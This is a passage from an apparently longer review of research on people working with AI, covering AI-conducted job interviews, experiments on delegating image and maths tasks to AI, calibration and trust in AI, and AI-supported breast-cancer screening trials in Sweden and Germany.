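Of the 173 recruiters who answered, 133 had already evaluated interviews conducted by the AI. In the experiment, most recruiters gave higher scores and more offers to applicants the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves, so many must have predicted the opposite of what they and their colleagues had been doing. An individual recruiter could easily miss a difference of one offer in a hundred applicants, which may explain why so many expected no change, but not why pessimists so outnumbered optimists.

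METR's programmers made the opposite mistake and overrated the AI. In both cases, people had used AI at work but had no comparison group. A firm that had relied on its recruiters' opinions might never have tried AI interviews.

### What applicants chose

When applicants could choose between an AI and a recruiter, 78% chose the AI. The procedure may have inflated this figure, because the AI called those who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked and then asked them to decide. According to Chicago Booth Review, the researchers suggest that applicants may have liked the convenience and the standardised questions, or thought an AI would be fairer. Survey answers partly fit the last explanation. Among applicants interviewed by the AI, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. But only 14% of applicants who received the survey completed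 it.

Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. If a firm let everyone choose and then compared the results, the AI would look worse than it was because it would have interviewed weaker applicants. Assigning applicants at random avoids this problem.

### Why interviewing differs from advising

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the AI and the recruiter answered the same question, so the recruiter could save effort by copying the AI. The voice agent produced a recording and a transcript but no decision, so recruiters still had to make their own, and the agent's work may have increased the effort this took. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review interviews conducted by the AI, which offsets some of the saving from automation.

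The arrangement also avoids some of the difficulty that radiologists had with overlapping evidence, because recruiters first learn what an applicant said in the interview from the transcript. And since the firm assigns all the interviews to the AI in advance, recruiters don't have to judge for each applicant whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Their pessimism about the AI could therefore do less damage.

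Some of it may still have affected their decisions. Recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when the AI had done the interviewing. They also depend on the AI for what they see. If it misunderstands an accent or doesn't ask about a gap in someone's work history, they may have no way to recover the missing information.

The transcripts suggest that the AI usually collected more information. It covered ten or more of the 14 possible topics in 50% of its interviews, compared with 25% for recruiters. Recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant did not meet a requirement. Applicants whose interviews covered more topics were more likely to receive offers, though much of that difference disappeared once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores and other applicant characteristics.

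The experiment can't show that better questioning explains the whole gain, because recruiters evaluated the applicants they had interviewed themselves, while the AI's applicants went to a recruiter who had not met them. Recruiters may judge applicants differently when they haven't met them, whoever asked the questions. A further group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have separated the two effects. The results also come from one firm and one kind of entry-level job. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study was finished.

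### Adding a rating to the interview

The startup micro1 uses a mixed arrangement for technical jobs, in which its AI interviews applicants and rates their skills. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps recruiters choose whom to send to a final interview. Two of the researchers work at micro1.

In the first experiment, all 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report from it. The others saw only the résumé and an automated score based on it. A hiring manager then assessed the chosen candidates without knowing which recruiter had picked each one, and passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The gap of 17.5 points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

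Unlike the algorithms in Dell'Acqua's experiment, this AI had information that recruiters couldn't get from the application. In a second experiment, the AI found that about 21% of the candidates who completed the interview showed no proficiency in a required skill they had listed on their résumé. The AI's report helped most for junior jobs, where résumés contain the least information. In past data from the platform, adding the report to the usual information about candidates raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others.

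The second experiment made the AI interview a normal part of applying, and 75% of those invited did not complete it. The finalists again had a higher pass rate than those from the ordinary process, by 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Aka and colleagues could not separate the value of the AI's information from the effect of keeping only applicants motivated enough to spend 30 to 40 minutes on the interview.

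Applicants may object more to recorded interviews than to being scored by AI. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly varied the next step for 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. When applicants only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Completion was 68% for a live video interview with a person and 40% for an interview with recorded answers to set questions. Telling applicants that an AI rather than a person would score the recording lowered completion by only about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

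### Whose scores predict later employment?

Avery and colleagues also compared how well AI and human scores predict what happens to applicants. Four professional evaluators and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews from 2024, using the same criteria. The tool worked only from transcripts. It used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. About a year later, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for roughly 80% of the applicants.

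The table shows how much more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome about a year later | AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Employed, if unemployed when applying | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

The AI's scores predicted all three outcomes better than the human scores did, but neither predicted much. The AI's score accounted for 2.0% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the human score for 0.6%. Seniority is also a doubtful measure of success, because some applicants presumably held senior jobs before they applied, and the researchers had not preregistered it.

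For dividing work, it matters more whether the human score adds anything to the AI's. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so each could have captured something different. But adding the human score to the AI's left the variation explained at 2.0%, so on this measure the evaluators contributed almost nothing that the AI had missed. Adding the score that another automated tool gave the applicant's CV raised the figure to 3.0%.

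The evaluators' scoring habits may be part of the reason. Those who gave an applicant's first answer a high score tended to score the other four highly too, with correlations above 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Their scores also drifted over the day. Recruiters choosing their own future colleagues might take more care than these four evaluators, who each scored about 250 recordings for a fixed wage.

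Finding a job somewhere is also an imperfect sign of being good at the job on offer, because it partly reflects how hard someone is looking. In Aka and colleagues' data, 23% of those who passed the AI interview reported a new job five months later, compared with 21% of those who failed it and 16% of those who never completed it. The scoring tool in Avery and colleagues' study may even have helped cause the outcomes it predicted. Its maker's interview platform serves more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies, so an applicant who scored well in the study might have got a job elsewhere because the same tool scored them well again.

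### The applicants nobody hired

A firm's own records have a larger gap, since they show only how the people it hired turned out. When a recruiter overrules an AI and rejects someone, the firm never learns whether the recruiter or the AI was right. It therefore can't use these records to measure whether recruiters rely on the AI too much or too little, and an AI trained on them learns only about the kinds of people that earlier recruiters chose.

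Random assignment made Jabarian and Henkel's groups alike at the start, so the difference in retained workers per 100 applicants is a fair comparison of the two processes. But it doesn't show how many good applicants each process lost. That depends on how many applicants would have stayed in the job for a month if hired, which can't be worked out from the results. If 15 in every 100 would have stayed, the process with human interviewers lost 10.4 of them and the one with AI interviewers lost 9.6, so both were poor at finding suitable people. If only 6 in 100 would have stayed, the losses were 1.4 and 0.6, so AI interviews more than halved them.

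Dell'Acqua avoided the gap by using maths scores that existed for every applicant, but this meant measuring test results instead of job performance. Avery and colleagues followed applicants whether or not they had scored well, but could measure only whether they were employed anywhere. To learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job itself, a firm would have to hire a small random sample of them, including some it expected to fail.

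## Experiments in which people choose which tasks to hand over

The recruiters in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment did not choose which applicants the AI interviewed. People who decide case by case whether to hand work to an AI need to judge their own ability as well as the AI's. Online experiments can test both judgments because the researchers know the right answer to every case, including the ones people hand over.

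In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared people who could delegate to an AI with an AI that could delegate to people. Participants identified what a photograph showed by choosing among ten categories, each illustrated with 13 examples. The 100 photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The AI was Inception v3, a 2016 image classifier that gives each category a score estimating the chance that it is correct.

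### Who should do the delegating

In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly split them into three groups. Participants earned a fixed fee plus 5 cents per right answer. One group classified every image alone. Another could press a button to delegate an image to the AI, whose answer then counted as their own. People in this group knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answer.

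The remaining group also classified every image, and the researchers later used their answers to work out how the AI would have done if it could delegate. The AI's answer counted unless its best score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, in which case the person's answer was used.

| Arrangement | Images right (of 100) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7 |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0 |
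| AI alone | 77.0 |
| AI that can delegate to people | 87.0 |
| Right whenever either party is right | 89.9 |

Only delegation by the AI achieved synergy. Delegation by people did not clearly achieve even augmentation, since the 2.4-point difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). The AI also gained from working with people much weaker than itself. Only 3 of the 146 people in the last group would have lowered its score.

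The AI could gain this much because people often succeeded where it failed. The table implies that the average person correctly classified about 12.9 (56%) of the 23 images the AI got wrong. The AI's scores predicted its errors well, so it recovered 10 of those 12.9. The exact threshold mattered little, as any value between 0.65 and 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%.

People could have gained even more by delegating. The AI was right on about 64% of the images that the average person got wrong, so someone who delegated exactly those images would have gained 18.2 points, but the actual gain was 2.4 points.

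The 87% is a calculation, however, and nobody in the experiment received only the images on which the AI had low confidence. A person who spends an hour on only hard images might tire sooner, or might find the work more interesting and try harder.

### Dislike of algorithms or poor self-knowledge

People might delegate badly because they don't know a good rule, because they dislike relying on an algorithm, or because they can't tell which images they will get wrong. To separate these explanations, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate freely. The researchers advised another group to delegate every image they rated below 4. In a third group, the software applied that rule automatically.

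| | Free choice | Rule explained | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images delegated | 13.1% | 34.2% | 33.5% |
| Images right | 74.8% | 76.7% | 77.5% |

The group given the advice delegated more than twice as often as the group without it, which people who disliked the AI would not have done. Enforcing the rule had almost no effect beyond that of explaining it. People in all three groups were more likely to delegate images they felt unsure about. The extra delegation only brought the team level with the AI alone, at 77%.

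The researchers concluded that people lacked metaknowledge. The next table gives the averages from their fitted lines for people who could delegate freely, by how many people classified each image correctly without AI.

| People who get the image right alone | Average certainty (1–4) | Share who delegate it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7 | 3% |
| 75% | 3.0 | 15% |
| 60% | 2.9 | 21% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 22% |

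People felt less certain as images got harder, but only among the easier images. They felt almost as sure about an image that one in five people could classify correctly as about one that three in five could, and nearly four in five chose to classify the harder image themselves rather than hand it over.

People had some self-knowledge. Among the images they kept, they were right 87% of the time when their certainty was 4 and 43% when it was 1. If people's answers under the enforced rule had been 87% accurate, and the AI had got its usual 77% of the rest, the team would have scored about 84%. It scored 77.5%, so either the "certain" answers were less reliable in that group or the AI did worse than usual on the images it received. Both are plausible. The researchers suspect that some people overstated their certainty to avoid automatic delegation, and images that are hard for a person may well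 be hard for a classifier too. Some of the loss that the researchers attribute to poor metaknowledge may therefore come from images that were hard for both.

A later experiment also weakens the argument that people are not reluctant to delegate. In February 2021, 289 people did the same task, and about half of them saw the right answer and the AI's answer after each image. This feedback changed neither how much they delegated (about 12% in both groups) nor how accurate they were (53% without it and 54% with it). The low scores fit other reports of poor work on Mechanical Turk during the COVID-19 pandemic. Anyone scoring 54% could have gained more than 20 percentage points by delegating every image, without having to judge which ones to hand over. But half the participants delegated at most one or two images in a hundred. They may not have realised how badly they were doing, even with feedback,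 or they may have preferred to answer themselves. The evidence that people are willing to use the AI comes mainly from people who had been told when to use it.

### Separating ability from calibration

People can misjudge their general ability as well as particular cases. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, a 2024 working paper since published in *Management Science*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues measured how much misjudging general ability hurts performance. They asked 732 people on Prolific to look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were over 21, and none were aged between 20 and 22.

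Before giving their own estimates, 493 randomly chosen participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They were therefore deciding how far to defer to the AI, not whether to delegate to it. The AI was a face-reading model published in 2018, and they knew that it was calibrated, better than the average person and worse than the best. The other 239 participants never saw the AI's estimates.

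The researchers measured ability and calibration on the photographs without AI. Ability is accuracy, *A*, when an estimate above 50% counts as "over 21". Confidence is the probability the person gives to the answer they lean towards, so an estimate of 20% counts as 80% confidence that the face is under 21. If *K* is a person's average confidence, their calibration score is

*C* = −|*K* − *A*|.

A person's calibration score is their accuracy minus their average confidence. Two people who are both right on 65% of the photographs have the same ability, but if one has an average confidence of 68% and the other 85%, their calibration scores are −3 and −20 points. The average participant's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points, and about 80% of participants were overconfident.

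The study measured ability and calibration on one set of photographs and the AI's benefit on another, which avoids the statistical mistake that Yu and colleagues identified in radiology. In the group without AI, better-calibrated people were no more accurate than others of the same measured ability, so calibration was not just a second measure of skill.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5% to 72.4%. The gain was 2.2 points smaller for people whose ability was one standard deviation higher, and 1.4 points larger for people whose calibration was one standard deviation better. These estimates imply the following gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

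| Gain from AI (percentage points) | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| High ability | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Weak participants who knew they were weak gained the most. Overconfident participants lost the most on photographs where the AI was right, which suggests they relied on it too little. Underconfident participants lost the most on photographs where it was wrong, which suggests they relied on it too much. Although participants could see the AI's estimate, 68% of them did worse than if they had copied it every time.

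AI also narrowed the differences between people. The gap in predicted accuracy between participants at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it, a fall of 34%. Caplin and colleagues calculated that if everyone's confidence matched their accuracy, the gap without AI would hardly change, but the gap with AI would shrink to 2.30 points, 61% smaller than without it. Miscalibration matters so much in this calculation because weak participants, who had the most to gain from AI, were also among the least calibrated.

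This is an untested projection. The researchers randomised access to the AI but not calibration, so people who judged themselves accurately may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read the instructions. Adjusting for scores on a reasoning test left the result unchanged, which rules out differences in those scores as the explanation. The researchers cite training courses that improved calibration, some lasting less than an hour, but did not test whether a trained person would then gain more from AI.

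The measure also captures only general self-knowledge. Someone with a perfect score may know how much weight to give the AI overall but not which images to hand over, like the person in the 100-case example who was "80% sure" every time. Fügener and colleagues' participants needed to know both. Martin found the same pattern as Caplin and colleagues among the radiologists reading chest X-rays when he compared average confidence with average accuracy. When he instead compared confidence with accuracy within ten bands of confidence, the association between calibration and gains from AI was no longer significant (*p* = 0.24).

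### Judging an AI as if it were a person

People who know their own abilities can still go wrong if they misread the AI's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They call this human projection, and write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for the AI as

λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for the AI),

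where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for full projection. The person then treats the AI as having a single level of ability, as a teacher might with a pupil. Among pupils, failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. With an AI whose failures follow some other pattern, both inferences can be wrong.

Suppose someone thinks a maths chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects it to perform like a student. Strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. The chatbot then fails an easy problem. Weak students fail easy problems ten times as often as strong students (20% against 2%), so the person's estimate of the chance that the chatbot is strong drops from 50% to about 9%.

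But suppose the chatbot's success doesn't depend on how hard people find a problem. A strong chatbot solves 85% of both easy and hard problems, and a weak one solves 65%. A weak chatbot is then only 2.3 times as likely to fail as a strong one (35% against 15%), so the failure should lower the chance that the chatbot is strong only to 30%.

| What the chatbot does | Chance it is strong, judged as a student | Correct chance |
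|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 30% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% | 30% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 57% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% | 57% |

Judging the chatbot as if it were a student leads to large mistakes when its results would be surprising in a person, such as failing an easy problem or solving a hard one. It does little harm when the chatbot fails a hard problem or solves an easy one.

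### Predicting ChatGPT's maths

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which an AI's failures were unrelated to how hard people found them. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults on Prolific who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems people found easy and about the same share of those they found hard.

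In late 2023, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers to maths problems and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. The first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Their predictions fell with difficulty half as steeply as the second group's predictions about people. But the most optimistic tenth of the second group made almost the same predictions about people as the first group made about ChatGPT, as if the first group had imagined ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths.

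Participants then saw one of ChatGPT's results and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. A success on one of the hardest problems raised their prediction by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The smaller effect is more convincing evidence that participants were judging ChatGPT's general ability. After a success on a hard problem, they may have raised their prediction only because the two problems were similar. But that reasoning would also have made a failure on a hard problem lower their prediction more than a failure on an easy one, and it lowered it less.

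These predictions were wrong for ChatGPT 3.5, but they were a reasonable starting point for people who knew little about the AI. Human difficulty would have been a fair guide to an AI that failed on the same tasks as people. Projection becomes harmful when people keep relying on it after seeing how the AI performs.

### Choosing after sixty results

In an experiment in August 2024, participants faced two kinds of problem, marked in different colours. People solved 78% of the easy kind and 23% of the hard kind, while the AI solved 66% of each. For each of 60 problems, 30 of each kind, participants chose a person or the AI to solve it and then saw whether the answer was right. Afterwards, they chose who would solve ten more of each kind.

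The best choice was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI, with an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can't settle on this split, because they would conclude that an AI that beats people on hard problems is more capable and must beat them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that such a person ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing. A person who never uses the AI can continue that way indefinitely, because they see no results that could change their mind.

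The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. They gave one group "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers, and gave the other a "black box".

| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |

The differences in over-adoption (*p* = 0.016) and best choices (*p* = 0.046) are both significant, though the two groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but no increase in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were harder for humans, so they told people in the second sample that one kind of problem was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level.

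Projection was also far from complete, since more than half of the "Morgan" group found the best split. Over-adoption did fairly little harm here. Using the AI for everything gives an expected 13.2 right answers, 1.2 fewer than the best split. Using people for everything gives only 10.1, so rejecting the AI altogether would be a much worse mistake in this setting.

### Parents and a chatbot's odd mistakes

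People sometimes reject a useful AI because its errors look absurd. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a library that people have checked, so when it fails, it gives sound advice about something else.

Suppose a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. A parent who judges Dewey as they would a person will conclude from the baby-food answer that it can't follow a simple question. However, Dewey chooses answers using a mathematical measure of similarity between texts, which can rate two questions as similar when no human would.

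In July and August 2024, the researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained useless answers, which were either understandable or bizarre. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless.

After the bizarre failures, participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell by 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen bizarre failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others (*p* = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) asked Dewey a question. These numbers are small, so the evidence on later use is weak.

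The experiment clearly shows that people react more strongly to bizarre errors. It gives weaker evidence that they are mistaken to do so. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that users find most of Dewey's answers very useful, so two bad ones were a poor sample of its work. But a bizarre match could indicate a faulty matching system, and the researchers did not test whether systems that make more bizarre errors are also less accurate overall.

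Participants in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reacted similarly when they rated an AI that had to highlight people near railway tracks. Their ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the missed person was easy for a human to see.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

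One chatbot now does many jobs, so people can form an opinion of it on one task and act on that opinion in another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* measured this spillover, and also found that people revise their beliefs about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Its 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order, with ten cases of each. The AI followed a script that made it right in 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of the trip-planning cases and 90% of the picture cases. In each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or delegate to the AI, then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's accuracy again.

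The correct revision depends on how firmly a person holds their starting belief. The researchers measured this by asking people what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Let *m* be the correct belief before the new answer, and let *n* measure firmness as a number of imagined earlier answers. After the *t*-th real answer, Bayes' rule changes the belief by

(*f* − *m*)/(*n* + *t*),

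where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a participant begins the grammar task believing that the AI is 70% accurate, as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. A wrong first answer should lower the belief by 0.7/10, or 7 points. The measured rate was 0.52 of the correct step, which gives a fall of less than 4 points. After all ten answers, three right and seven wrong, Bayes' rule gives 49%. A person who revises at half that rate still believes the AI is about 60% accurate, when it is right 30% of the time.

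Participants' starting beliefs about the AI came partly from the previous task. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers count this as an error because the AI's accuracy levels on different tasks were unrelated in their experiment. With real models, some carry-over makes sense, since a model that is better at one task is often better at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives stronger evidence of a mistake, because its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

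Participants' beliefs about the AI and about themselves both affected delegation. A participant who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher had about 21% higher odds of delegating the next case, and one who was 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds. Before seeing any answers, participants who trusted automation more also gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, by 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

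The scripted accuracy levels limit how far the results apply to everyday use. The grammar task was to say whether a sentence was correct, so an AI that is right 30% of the time does worse than a coin toss. People may revise their beliefs faster or slower about an AI with a less unusual record.

### What a different AI changes

For delegation by the AI to succeed, the AI has to be less confident on the cases it gets wrong, and people have to get enough of those cases right. The AI need not be very accurate. When Fügener and colleagues blurred the images, Inception v3's accuracy dropped from 77% to 54%, but delegating to people would still have raised accuracy to about 63%.

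Neither condition held well in a recent study of a language model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from reading comprehension to detecting deception. The model alone answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. Using the model's confidence to choose which questions went to people raised the score only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Handing over questions based on confidence gained 0.4 of a possible 8.9 percentage points, compared with 10 of 12.9 for Inception v3.

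Handing over part of a question was more promising. Xu and colleagues had the model split the questions it was least confident about into smaller ones and pass people only the parts where its confidence was low. On reading comprehension, this scored 25 points higher than people working unaided, but it made no difference on detecting deception. These results come from only 122 questions.

The harm from projection also depends on the model. If a newer model solves nearly every school maths problem, people lose little by using it for all of them. But Kelly and colleagues showed that current models still fail on some questions that people find trivial, and a user who sees such a failure could wrongly conclude that the model is no good at difficult work.

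The researchers measured people's overconfidence and their uniform certainty about hard images on people's own answers, so a new model doesn't remove these weaknesses. It can, however, increase the losses they cause. In Fügener and colleagues' second experiment, people who delegated freely kept 87 of the 100 images and got roughly three-quarters of them right. If they did the same with an AI that was 95% accurate on every image, the team would get about 78 right, 17 fewer than the AI alone. With the 2016 classifier, they scored only about 2 points below the AI. To avoid the larger loss, a person would need to know only that the AI is better than they are on every image, even if they couldn't tell which images they find hard.

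## Breast-cancer screening: splitting scans by an AI risk score

Participants in Fügener and colleagues' experiments delegated badly because they could not tell which images they would get wrong. A fixed rule avoids this problem by using the AI's score to decide who handles each case. Several European countries have tested such rules in breast screening, which offers healthy women regular mammograms (breast X-rays) to find cancer early.

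Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they work independently, and if either finds the scan suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Britain the second reader can see the first reader's verdict, and a third may settle disagreements. Fewer than 1% of British scans show signs of cancer, so most of this work confirms that nothing is wrong. Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011–2016 in which screening detected about 70% of cancers.

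### One radiologist or two

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the scans for the radiologists.

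According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, 100 women needed about 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of 200. That is 45% fewer, close to the measured reduction of 44%.

The table combines the trial's final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), with its earlier results on detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews those earlier results.

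| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

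Interval cancers are those found between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that the readers missed. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not establish a reduction.

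The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had just 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Even a 35% reduction in interval cancers would have meant only 0.6 fewer. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been found then or later, and others might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis, raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

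Some evidence counts against this explanation. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But MASAI covered one round of screening and did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. AJMC (2026) adds that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

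### A label and a late warning

Germany's PRAIM study kept two radiologists on every scan but let each choose between ordinary viewing software and an AI-supported viewer from the company Vara. The AI tagged the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the scan. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the viewer showed no AI result at first. If the radiologist dismissed such a scan, a feature Vara calls the safety net displayed a warning, highlighted the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The AI provided no assessment of the remaining scans.

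*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI, because in-situ cancers made up 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000 detected.

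Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the full adjusted difference in detection. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, since the other radiologist might have caught some.

### What readers' choices did to the comparison

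The German scans were not randomly assigned to groups. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software. This gave the AI group a larger share of easy scans, with 59.4% tagged "normal" compared with 53.3% in the control group.

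The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated each scan's chance of being in the AI group from who read it and whether it had the "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group.

Without this adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher with AI, and recalls were 16% higher instead of slightly lower. The adjustment treats all scans without the tag alike, although they range from slightly unusual to obviously suspicious. The AI viewer would look less useful than it was if radiologists tended to read the most suspicious of these in their usual software, and more useful if they tended to read them in the AI viewer.

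As a check, the researchers estimated the effect of a placebo intervention, which should have been zero. They got 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but the data would still fit a bias of 10 percentage points, which is more than half the estimated benefit.

### Routing and display

An AI can change screening by determining how many radiologists read a scan or by showing them its scores and marks. MASAI used AI in both ways for one group and in neither way for the control group, so the trial measured only their combined effect.

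Even so, the effects of routing and display can be roughly separated. Routing explains the reduction in readings. It is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected, which are more likely due to display, because no scan had more initial readers than in the control group and most had one fewer.

PRAIM comes closer to testing display alone, since two radiologists read every scan with or without AI. But it lacked random assignment, so it can't measure that effect reliably, and it doesn't show what would happen if one radiologist were removed. A trial would need four groups to separate the effects of display and routing: standard double reading, double reading with display, routing without display, and routing with display.

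If showing radiologists the AI's output did increase detection, it worked better than in the chest X-ray experiment, where seeing the AI's predictions did not help on average. Sánchez suggests that AI helps when its output is easy to check. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look again, whereas CheXpert gave only a probability. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

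Some studies have hidden the AI's output from radiologists while they made their first judgement. In ScreenTrustCAD, a scan with a high enough AI score went to a consensus discussion even if the radiologists had cleared it. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists did (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. Britain's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, also hid the AI's output from the ordinary readers. If they cleared a scan that the AI had flagged for recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks.

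### Rules that learn when to defer

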